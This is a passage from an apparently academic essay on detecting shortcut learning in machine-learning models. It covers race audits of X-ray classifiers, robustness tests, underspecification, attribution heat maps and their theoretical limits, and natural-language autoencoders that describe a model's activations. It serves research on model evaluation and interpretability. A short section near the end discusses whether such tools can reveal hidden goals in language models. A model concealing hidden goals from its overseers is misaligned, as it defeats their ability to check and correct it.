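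Researchers can count a model's errors by group without being able to see the signal. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared the error rates of chest X-ray models across patient groups in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. According to a summary by Gichoya and colleagues, the models wrongly declared Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients. The comparison revealed a possible harm, but it could not by itself show whether the models were using race.

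Even an extreme failure of this kind can have little effect on an overall score. In the Stanford test set that Glocker and colleagues used, 897 of the 15,510 X-rays with an effusion came from Black patients. Their network detected about 77% of all effusions. If it had missed all 897 of those from Black patients, it would still have detected about 73% of the total.

But a model can be audited by race only if patients' race was recorded, and only two of the six X-ray collections in Yang's study included it. Shortcut testing has the same limitation. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to detect a disparity. The Stanford network detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients. A hospital with only 50 Black patients who had an effusion would measure their detection rate with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to reveal that difference. *Research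 integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that a model can perform acceptably for a broad racial group while missing disease in particular communities within it.

It is also hard to tell from error rates alone why a network does worse on one group. In Boston, the network wrongly classified 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients as healthy. When Glocker and colleagues matched the groups for age and disease, the figures were 21% and 20%. So the difference came largely from the patients' ages and diseases, and perhaps not from the network using race as a shortcut. Whatever the cause, the network would still miss disease more often in Black patients at that hospital. For effusion at Stanford, matching the groups did not close the gap, and the researchers could not establish why. The labels might also be wrong more often for some groups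 if doctors had misdiagnosed those groups in the past.

Pure reliabilists can claim the audits as a success for their view, because the auditors needed to know only how often the networks were wrong about patients of each race, not what the networks were responding to. If a model is much less reliable for Black patients, a doctor's belief in its output about a Black patient is less justified, whatever caused the difference. But reliabilists must admit that the auditors did not learn from the test scores which groups to compare. They chose race because they knew about inequality in medicine, and they had to name it before they could test for it.

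Explanationists can point out that the audits did not establish how to fix the models. Removing information about race might help the heart networks that Brown and colleagues tested, but removing information about age probably would not have helped the acne network. Choosing a remedy, and predicting whether it will work at another hospital, requires some idea of the cause. This is a strong argument for studying how a model works, though it concerns how to repair the model more than whether to believe it.

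The race studies also count against a strict explanationism that requires knowing every feature that might influence a model. Even a network that was equally accurate for every group at every hospital would fail that requirement. A more modest explanationist could accept a result like Brown's, which provides evidence about whether race affects a model's errors without identifying the image pattern that reveals race.

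On the knowledge view, a doctor who has seen only the model's good overall score may be justified in believing the model when it reports that a Black patient has no effusion. But if the model often misses effusions in Black patients, the doctor could easily have been wrong, and so does not know this even when it is true. Given the same negative result for a White patient, the doctor might know that there is no effusion. The doctor cannot tell the two cases apart without the error rates for each group.

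## Can testing find a shortcut that nobody suspects?

The people who audited X-ray models by race had to think of race before they could compare error rates. Every targeted robustness test seems to have this limitation, since testers must first choose which feature to change. Explanationists can use this to argue against pure reliabilism. Reliabilists recommend better tests as an alternative to insight into the model, but if testers must already know which features the model uses, better tests depend on that insight. This argument assumes that a test requires a hypothesis about the model's features and that the hypothesis must come from insight into the model.

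### What a robustness test has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model robust means little until one says what it is robust to. Their definition has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is what someone changes, such as the source of the images. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Let T be the target's original value and Tₘ its value once somebody has set the modifier to m. The target is robust if

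d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where d measures the size of the change and α is the tolerance.

Suppose the target is the snow rule's accuracy and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The rule classifies 95% of the valley photographs correctly. If the domain contains only valley photographs taken at different times of day, the rule is robust as long as the snow stays visible. If the domain also includes the plateau, where snow is unrelated to species, accuracy there falls to 50% and the rule is not robust. A single failure within the domain is enough to make the rule not robust, however unlikely that failure is.

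Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. A domain that covered every possible change would be useless, because any model does badly under some conditions. So a tester has to choose something to vary, but it doesn't have to be a feature that the model uses. A tester can vary the hospital, the camera or the year without knowing which feature will cause trouble. To help people choose, Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking whether the conditions of use resemble the training conditions, whether they will change over time, whether people will adapt their behaviour to defeat the model, and whether the model's own predictions will alter the conditions. A hospital manager could answer most of these questions without knowing how the model works.

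A test therefore requires a less specific hypothesis than the explanationists' argument suggests. But a tester who varies the hospital may not vary the feature that matters. If the new hospital also puts drains into collapsed lungs, a network that relies on drains will still pass the test.

### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Suppose 1% of 5,000 test images are conflict cases, and a model that relies on the shortcut gets all 50 of them wrong. If it also gets 4% of the other images wrong, it scores about 95% instead of 96%. Nobody has a version of the model without the shortcut for comparison, so the lower score looks like ordinary imperfection. But the conflict cases make up a fifth of the model's 248 mistakes. Someone who looked through those mistakes might notice a pattern, as a radiologist did with the collapsed lungs that had no drain.

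Testers can't try every combination of features either. If a background can have or lack each of 20 features, such as snow, a fence or a shadow, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible backgrounds. Photographing one wolf and one husky against each would take more than two million photographs, and real backgrounds vary in far more than 20 ways.

Models with the same ordinary test score can also behave differently under other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 30 copies of a larger network that differed only in the last stage of training. They then tested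 all the copies on ordinary photographs, artificially degraded ones, and photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets to show how much the copies varied.

| Photographs | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
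| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on degraded ones. Still, all the copies did badly on pixelated photographs, and the differences between their scores were small compared with the drop they shared. Copies with nearly the same average score made different mistakes. On average, two copies of the standard network gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the photographs in unusual settings, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

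Copies can also differ in how much they use a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human judgements roughly equally well. They then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between a profession's similarity to the sentence about a woman and the real share of women in that profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

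A test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even if developers trained both in the same way on the same data. A hospital that retrains its model has to test it again. But explanationists have the same problem, because knowing that one copy relies on gender doesn't establish that another does.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Developers who find a shortcut usually try to remove it, and this can make the model rely more on a shortcut they haven't found. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with artificial images called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car beside another object, against a background, and the task is to tell town cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the town cars had a town background, and 95% had a town object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared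 with country roads and with country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two shortcuts were independent, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

The researchers used a training method that concentrates on whichever group of images has the highest error. It needs labels that sort the images into groups, so they supplied labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows each network's accuracy on the usual mix of images and how many percentage points it lost when one or both shortcuts were misleading.

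| Labels used | Usual mix | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

A developer who knew only about the background would have seen the loss fall from 15 points to 4 and might have thought the problem was solved, even though the loss from a misleading object had more than doubled. The retrained network did somewhat better when both shortcuts were misleading, but a test of the background alone would have made the retraining look much more successful than it was.

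Li and colleagues also found an unsuspected shortcut in real photographs. ImageNet had been in use for more than a decade when they reported that many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. None of the carton pictures in its validation set, which researchers normally use for scoring, have the watermark. A standard network got 48% of those pictures right, compared with 76% of all the validation images. But a low score in one category out of a thousand is easy to overlook.

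When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, the standard network's accuracy fell from 76% to 49%. The average drop across the models they tested was about 11 points, and several large models lost only 3 to 6. The shortcut probably explains only part of the standard network's drop. The average probability the network assigned to "carton" rose from less than 0.1% to nearly 8%, which seems too small to account for all 27 points. The watermark also covers part of the picture, which may make any object harder to recognise.

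### Methods that need no named feature

External validation is the simplest way to look for a shortcut that nobody has named. The COVID-19 networks lost half of their performance on images from elsewhere, which was evidence of a problem even if nobody had thought of the markers for left and right. But external validation misses shortcuts that also work at the new site. Freiesleben and Grote also point out that there may be no outside data, especially if the disease is rare or new.

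The result may also apply only to the copy of the model that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers at the start of the last training stage. The networks' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were similar in how closely their probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease for all four familiar camera types, but differed markedly for the new one.

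Another approach uses the model's own mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a network briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and then trained a second network that gave those examples extra weight. If ℓ is the penalty for an error on one example and λ is the extra weight, the second network minimises

λ × (sum of ℓ over the examples the first network got wrong) + (sum of ℓ over the rest).

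A briefly trained network should mostly have learned the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the first network's mistakes. After ordinary training, the network was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 72.6% of the time for its least accurate group. Training twice lowered the average to 93.3% and raised accuracy for the least accurate group to 86.7%.

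The method still needs some hypothesis about the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as λ and the length of the first round of training by checking the hardest group's accuracy on validation pictures with labelled backgrounds. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the hardest group's accuracy was only 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training whose settings had been chosen with the labels. Using just 119 labelled pictures worked about as well as using the full set, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to know about the shortcut to define the groups.

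Li and colleagues tested this method on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. After ordinary training, a network lost 15 points from a misleading background and 11 from a misleading object. When the method's first network went through the training data once, the final network lost 8 points from the background and 13 from the object. When the first network went through the data twice, the losses were 23 and 5. This seems to happen because a network learns the background first and comes to depend more on the object later, so its mistakes at any one time mainly reveal one of the shortcuts.

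For testing, however, the list of the first network's mistakes may be more useful than the retrained network. Someone who looked through 100 of those mistakes on the bird pictures would see about 19 waterbirds on land, and might well suspect the background for the first time.

Software can do part of the search for unsuspected shortcuts. Liu and colleagues mention earlier methods that cluster the data or look for groups on which a model makes many errors. A tester can then examine what the inputs in such a group have in common.

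A search through many groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on every kind of image, and a tester checks 1,000 random groups of 50 images. The model will score 88% or less on about 38 of those groups. The tester therefore has to check any suspicious group on new images. A person must also decide whether a real failure comes from a shortcut, since a model may do badly on dark photographs just because they are hard.

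### When the shortcut never fails in the data

These methods can't reveal a shortcut unless the data contain some conflict cases. Oh and Jin ask what would happen if there were none. Their example is the way staff arrange a patient's body for an X-ray. Suppose that no available population includes a sick patient positioned as a healthy patient would be, or the reverse. One model detects the disease and another detects the position. The argument then runs as follows:

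1. For every available patient, the disease and the position point to the same answer.
2. So the two models give the same answer for every available patient.
3. A validation record depends only on the model's answers and the correct answers.
4. So the two models have identical validation records, and nobody can use those records to tell them apart.

Testing another population doesn't help, because the records will still be identical unless the position is misleading there, in which case the shortcut was not of this kind.

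A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy one would settle the question. The data contain no such patient, so someone has to produce the case on purpose. Oh and Jin describe two ways. One is to edit an X-ray to show the disease without changing the position. The other is to find a population in which the link is known to break, such as a ward where staff position everybody alike. The second way seems to conflict with the first premise, because the ward would be an available population in which position doesn't predict disease. The premise and the second way fit together better if "available" means the populations that people have thought of testing.

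The argument is valid, but its first premise describes an extreme case. Most of the documented shortcuts failed for at least some of the available patients. If one patient in 1,000 is a conflict case, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though testers might take the model's error for an ordinary mistake. A feature that agreed with the disease wherever anyone used the model would not strictly be a shortcut, so the argument matters most when the agreement could end later, for example because a hospital changes how its staff position patients.

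It also gives explanationists less support than it may seem to. Oh and Jin hold that we must supplement validation records with a commitment about the phenomenon. Editing the X-ray properly requires knowing which changes count as signs of the disease, and choosing the ward requires knowing how its staff work. Neither task requires knowing what happens inside the model.

A simple model of an epidemic shows how we can use knowledge of the subject to choose between two models with the same record. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can reveal only this difference. Two versions of the model with different values of β and D can therefore fit the early data equally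 well.

| β | D (days) | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | about 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | about 4.5% |

More data from the first weeks would not help much, and inspecting the model would not help at all. Each version is a short set of equations and two numbers, all of them visible, and nothing in them shows which version is right. Epidemiologists can instead estimate D by studying patients and β by studying how people mix.

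### Testing the core feature instead

Testers who know the subject can look for a shortcut that nobody has guessed by changing the core feature and seeing whether the answer changes. They usually know what the core feature is, because it defines the task. If someone removes the wolf from a photograph and the snow rule still answers "wolf", the answer must depend on something other than the wolf. The experiments that withheld the image from multimodal models, or painted over a polyp, used this method.

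Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, apply the idea to models that predict whether a drug will interact with a protein. The interaction should depend on particular parts of the protein. The researchers alter some of the parts that prior knowledge identifies as relevant, and then alter an equal number chosen at random from elsewhere. For each input they calculate

score = |r| / (|r| + |s|),

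where r is the median change in the model's output after changes to relevant parts and s is the median change after changes to other parts. A score near 1 means that the relevant parts matter much more, and 0.5 means that both kinds of change have equally large effects. Models with similar accuracy had substantially and consistently different scores, a difference that accuracy alone did not reveal.

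The test can raise suspicion about a model without anyone having to name the shortcut, but it can't prove that the model uses one or rule it out. A low score could also occur because the prior knowledge is wrong about which parts matter. Tarantino and colleagues note that the median can also be close to zero if changes to the relevant parts have large effects in opposite directions. A model with a high score may respond strongly to the core feature and still give some weight to something else.

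Testers can also keep the core feature and randomise everything else, much as a drug trial randomises patients. The test images in UrbanCars come close to this, because each kind of background and object appears equally often with each kind of car. The reported drops in accuracy imply that an ordinarily trained network would average about 74% on these images, compared with 98% on the usual mix. That gap would reveal a problem even to testers who had not suspected that the network was using objects such as fire hydrants.

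Randomising also means that testers don't need to try all of the million possible backgrounds, because a random sample is enough to estimate average accuracy across them. If each of the 20 features is present in a random half of the photographs, a model that relies heavily on any one of them will do badly. The snow rule, for example, would be right about half the time. But a model that failed only when several features occurred together could still pass. Testers can randomise only what they can change, and pasting animals onto new backgrounds may also produce pictures so unnatural that a good model fails on them.

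### Where test hypotheses come from

The documented cases show that researchers have found shortcuts by several routes.

| Shortcut | What led researchers to it | Did they need insight into the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hans and the questioner's posture | Checking whether Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer | No |
| Word overlap in HANS | Thinking about which simple rules would fit the training sentences | No |
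| Chest drains | A radiologist's review of the network's mistakes | No |
| Race | Knowledge of inequality in medicine | No |
| Side markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Maps of the image regions that mattered, followed by marker swaps | Yes |
| Asthma and the risk of death | Reading the model's rules and knowing how hospitals treat asthma | Yes |

So a tester doesn't need insight into the model to form a hypothesis. Pfungst established that Hans depended on the questioner before he suspected that the cue was a head movement. However, the table can't show how often each route works, because it includes only shortcuts that somebody found. Grote and colleagues describe work on robustness as mostly trial and error, in which developers combine knowledge of the subject with outside data, explanation methods and repeated retraining.

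Explanationists can claim part of this as support for their view. Testers came up with most of the successful tests by drawing on their knowledge of how features relate to the thing predicted, which is one part of mechanistic insight. A pure reliabilist can reply that testers needed this knowledge to find out how reliable the model was, but a user who has the results doesn't. That reply is consistent with pure reliabilism, but it means that someone who understood only statistics would be a poor tester of medical models.

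Knowledge of the subject helps least when the wrong feature lies inside the right one. Suppose a network responds to a faint texture that one hospital's scanner adds to cloudy patches in the lungs. Covering the lungs removes both the patches and the texture, so the network passes a test of the core feature. Randomising the rest of the image leaves both in place. A radiologist who knew everything about pneumonia would have no reason to think of the texture, and testing on images from another hospital with the same scanner would not expose it. Testers could compare scanners if they thought of it, but otherwise they would need some sign of what in the lungs the network was responding to.

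## Can explanation methods find a wrong reason?

Researchers use explanation methods to find shortcuts, such as a scanner's texture in the lungs, without having to guess them first. If the methods work, explanationists can say that insight into a model reveals problems that testers would miss. The methods have exposed some real shortcuts, but they can miss a shortcut or highlight one that the model doesn't use.

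### How a heat map assigns importance

Many post-hoc explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which colour each pixel according to how much it contributed to the answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made theirs by a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, which combine signals from the layer below. The method takes the network's final score and divides it among the neurons, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose a small network gives a photograph 6 points for "wolf":

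1. Two neurons contributed to the score, in the proportion 4 to 2, so they receive 4 points and 2 points.
2. The first neuron got three quarters of its input from a patch of snow and one quarter from the wolf's ear. It passes 3 points to the snow and 1 to the ear.
3. The second neuron got half of its input from each, so it passes 1 point to each.
4. The snow ends up with 4 points and the ear with 2, which still add up to 6.

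In general, let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, and let Rⱼ be the points that neuron j received. Neuron i then receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to a network's output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. A network that detects pneumonia and one that detects the texture a scanner leaves in the lung area of an image could produce the same map.

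### The photographs of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both did very well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, a neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other classifier, an older kind of model, often highlighted the lower left corner, where some of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier's answer much weaker but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

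They had found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow. To examine a whole collection, they made a map for every picture, shrank the maps to the same size, and used software to group similar ones. A person then looked at the clearly separate groups. The four for horses were pictures with a horse and rider, pictures with hurdles and other riding equipment, upright pictures with the tag, and wide pictures with the tag. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so it can't explain all of the classifier's success, though retellings sometimes suggest it does.

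The grouping also revealed that the neural network was using the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so software had filled in the edges of the others. For aeroplanes, the filled-in edges were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's answers.

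This is good evidence that an explanation method can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. Unlike automatic searches for groups on which a model fails, the method can work even when every answer is right. But the grouping depends partly on position, which is presumably why the same tag produced two groups. A shortcut that appears in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

### Models trained without labels

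A shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task labels. They adapted the relevance method to explain why a model gives two images similar embeddings.

One experiment used a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the test images from the NIH, but on those from an online collection its accuracy was 75.2% and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images (there were only 25, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points). The explanations indicated that PubMedCLIP gave positive images similar embeddings because of written annotations on them. Scoring the two sources separately would also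 have exposed the weakness, but that requires knowing where each image came from, which the explanation method does not.

The researchers found other shortcuts in general image models and in programs that detect manufacturing defects, and tried to correct some of them. The defect scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

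| Model and task | Original images | Changed images | Changed images after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, recognising types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, detecting defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, detecting defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

CLIP had relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks, so the researchers put a logo on every picture. To correct the model, they switched off the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. This restored its accuracy on pictures with the added logo without lowering it on the originals. CLIP's developers had trained it to match pictures with captions, a task in which writing in the picture often helps, so the shortcut came partly from the training method, not just the photographs.

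The defect detectors are the closest parallel to the texture in the lungs. D2Neighbors measures how far a picture is from pictures of flawless products. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but some of the score came from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues also divided the score by fineness of detail and found that most of the background's share came from very fine detail. When better software for shrinking the pictures smoothed that detail away, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures first largely solved the problem.

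The corrections are strong evidence that the explanations had identified something the models used. They are weaker evidence of how often explanations would miss a shortcut, because the researchers chose the changes to the images after seeing the explanations, and earlier work had already reported that classifiers used logos to recognise garbage trucks.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how often explanations fail only if they know which shortcuts are present. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they gave one class of images a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

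They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images made it answer with the marked class more than 85% of the time. They counted it as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and class. They made four kinds of heat map for images with the tag and compared each with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The comparison gives a score of 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

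| Images with a tag | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. For dogs, the scores for the two cases overlap almost completely, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. The maps also did badly at revealing the blurred background, even to a user who suspected it. And a user who had no reason to suspect the tag might look only at pictures without one, where the maps had no tag to highlight.

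Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's answers, either alone or with a heat map, a ranking of named concepts by how much they affected the answer, or a list of influential training examples. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

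| Shown with the answers | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing more | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who were both warned and shown the named concepts clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and the concept method requires someone to name the shortcut first. The researchers conclude that these explanation methods are ineffective against unknown shortcuts.

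This seems slightly too pessimistic. Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, and two of them left the sound classifier's at 4. An explanation that makes people hesitate about a faulty model is somewhat useful, even if they don't know what is wrong with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes another way to measure how well explanations help detect unknown shortcuts, also concludes that some may help. Ribeiro's students noticed the snow much more often after seeing explanations, but their case was unusually easy.

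### A limit on attribution scores

Some of these failures might disappear with better heat maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a popular family of methods has a limit that no improvement within the family can remove. An attribution method gives each feature of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

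- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a chosen set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both. The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether it responds to a small change in one feature. Take any rule for answering this from the scores alone. Let *p* be its chance of being right about a model that responds, and *q* its chance of being right about a model that doesn't, each measured on the model that the rule handles worst. For any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

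p + q ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already achieves a total of 1.

For example, suppose a model has only one feature, *s*, the share of the ground covered by snow. If a photograph has *s* = 0.6 and the baseline photograph has no snow, completeness requires the score for snow to equal the model's output at 0.6 minus its output at 0.

| Output as snow increases from 0 | Score for snow | Effect of slightly more snow |
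|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at *s* = 0.3, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily, passing 1 at *s* = 0.6 | 1 | Output rises |
| Always 0 | 0 | None |
| Rises to 1 at *s* = 0.3, then falls steadily, passing 0 at *s* = 0.6 | 0 | Output falls |

A score of 1 is compatible with no response to a small change, and a score of 0 is compatible with a strong one.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually useless. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods can also mislead on average, based on experiments on eight datasets. The question is also narrow. In the first row, the score correctly indicates that snow matters somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The proof also doesn't directly cover the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, whose scores add up to the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline.

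*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple models in which one group of features is correlated, but also shows that scoring features in groups can get around it. Tarantino and colleagues cite an experiment in which some maps stayed largely the same after researchers replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, so those maps can't be describing what the network learned.

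Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of changing the feature many times and recording the model's answers. This is a targeted robustness test, so it provides almost everything a reliabilist would want.

### Looking inside the network

Other methods try to identify what a network responds to, not only where it is in the input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that used a language model's internal activity to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns, and estimated how much each pattern affected the classifier's answer. A person then read text that activated each pattern, judged which patterns concerned gender, and switched those off. Afterwards,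 the classifier relied much less on gender and was more accurate on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

This result matters because the training data contained no conflict cases, such as a female professor, so tests on similar data could not have revealed the shortcut. Still, a tester who thought of gender could have created them by changing names and pronouns. The method would be more valuable for a cue that people can recognise when they see it but wouldn't have thought of.

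In a 2023 audit of skin lesion classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues looked for such cues by using a generative model to alter photographs so that a classifier would judge the same lesion more or less likely to be cancer. Dermatologists then compared the altered pictures and described the differences. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment, which dermatologists also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The researchers didn't have to name these features in advance. But two altered pictures of a lesion may differ in several ways, so researchers would need a further test that changes only the colours to confirm the effect of colour balance.

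### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a tool that puts a language model's internal activity into sentences. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers the model has computed at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

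One of their examples is a kind of shortcut. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only obvious clue, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

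In another case, the model was right for a reason its user might not have expected. The researchers had rigged its calculation tool to return 492 for a sum, but the model gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that training rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description contains two claims, that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the description's score.

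An experiment on a smaller model supports the objection. Before the main training, both copies learn from descriptions written by another AI. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a tool whose copies learned from descriptions that the AI had deliberately made false. It recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal tool, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normal tool, only 7.6% of claims were plausible. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 did much better. The text supported 64% of its claims about general themes, but only 24% of its claims about details.

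Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They advise looking for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-written poem and fed the difference back into the model, which changed its rhyme about half the time. Their critics reply that such a result shows that the activation affects the output, but not that the description of how it does so is correct. They object more strongly to how Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the tool to the public, as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

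The critics worry most about hidden goals and similar states, for which there may be no independent check. Shortcuts are easier to check. If a description suggests that a model relies on a patient's postcode, someone can change the postcode and see whether the model's output changes.

### From a highlighted feature to a wrong reason

An explanation can suggest that a model uses a feature, but that isn't enough to show that the model is right for the wrong reason. Someone must at least confirm that the feature affects the answers, because maps gave false alarms in Adebayo's experiments. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by cutting out the tag, and Kauffmann and colleagues did so by adding logos.

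Someone also has to know that the feature is a bad one. Oh and Jin's distinction between reliability and faithfulness implies that even a perfect description of the model would not reveal this. Dermatologists had to supply this knowledge in the audit of skin-lesion classifiers, as did the person who sorted the patterns for Marks and colleagues.

The same is true when developers use explanations during training. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalised a model for responding to parts of the input that people or software had marked as irrelevant. This penalty doesn't work well alone, because a tiny change to an image can greatly alter the scores an explanation gives its features, so they also penalised the model for responding to the marked parts after small changes to them. Their method made 20% fewer mistakes than earlier ones and could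 work with marks on only a fifth of the training examples, but it can't remove a shortcut that nobody has marked.

Explanations are therefore most useful at the start, for suggesting what to test. This helps when testers would not have thought of the feature themselves, as with the filled-in edges of the aeroplane pictures. A user who has the test results may not need the explanation too.

### Explanation against testing alone

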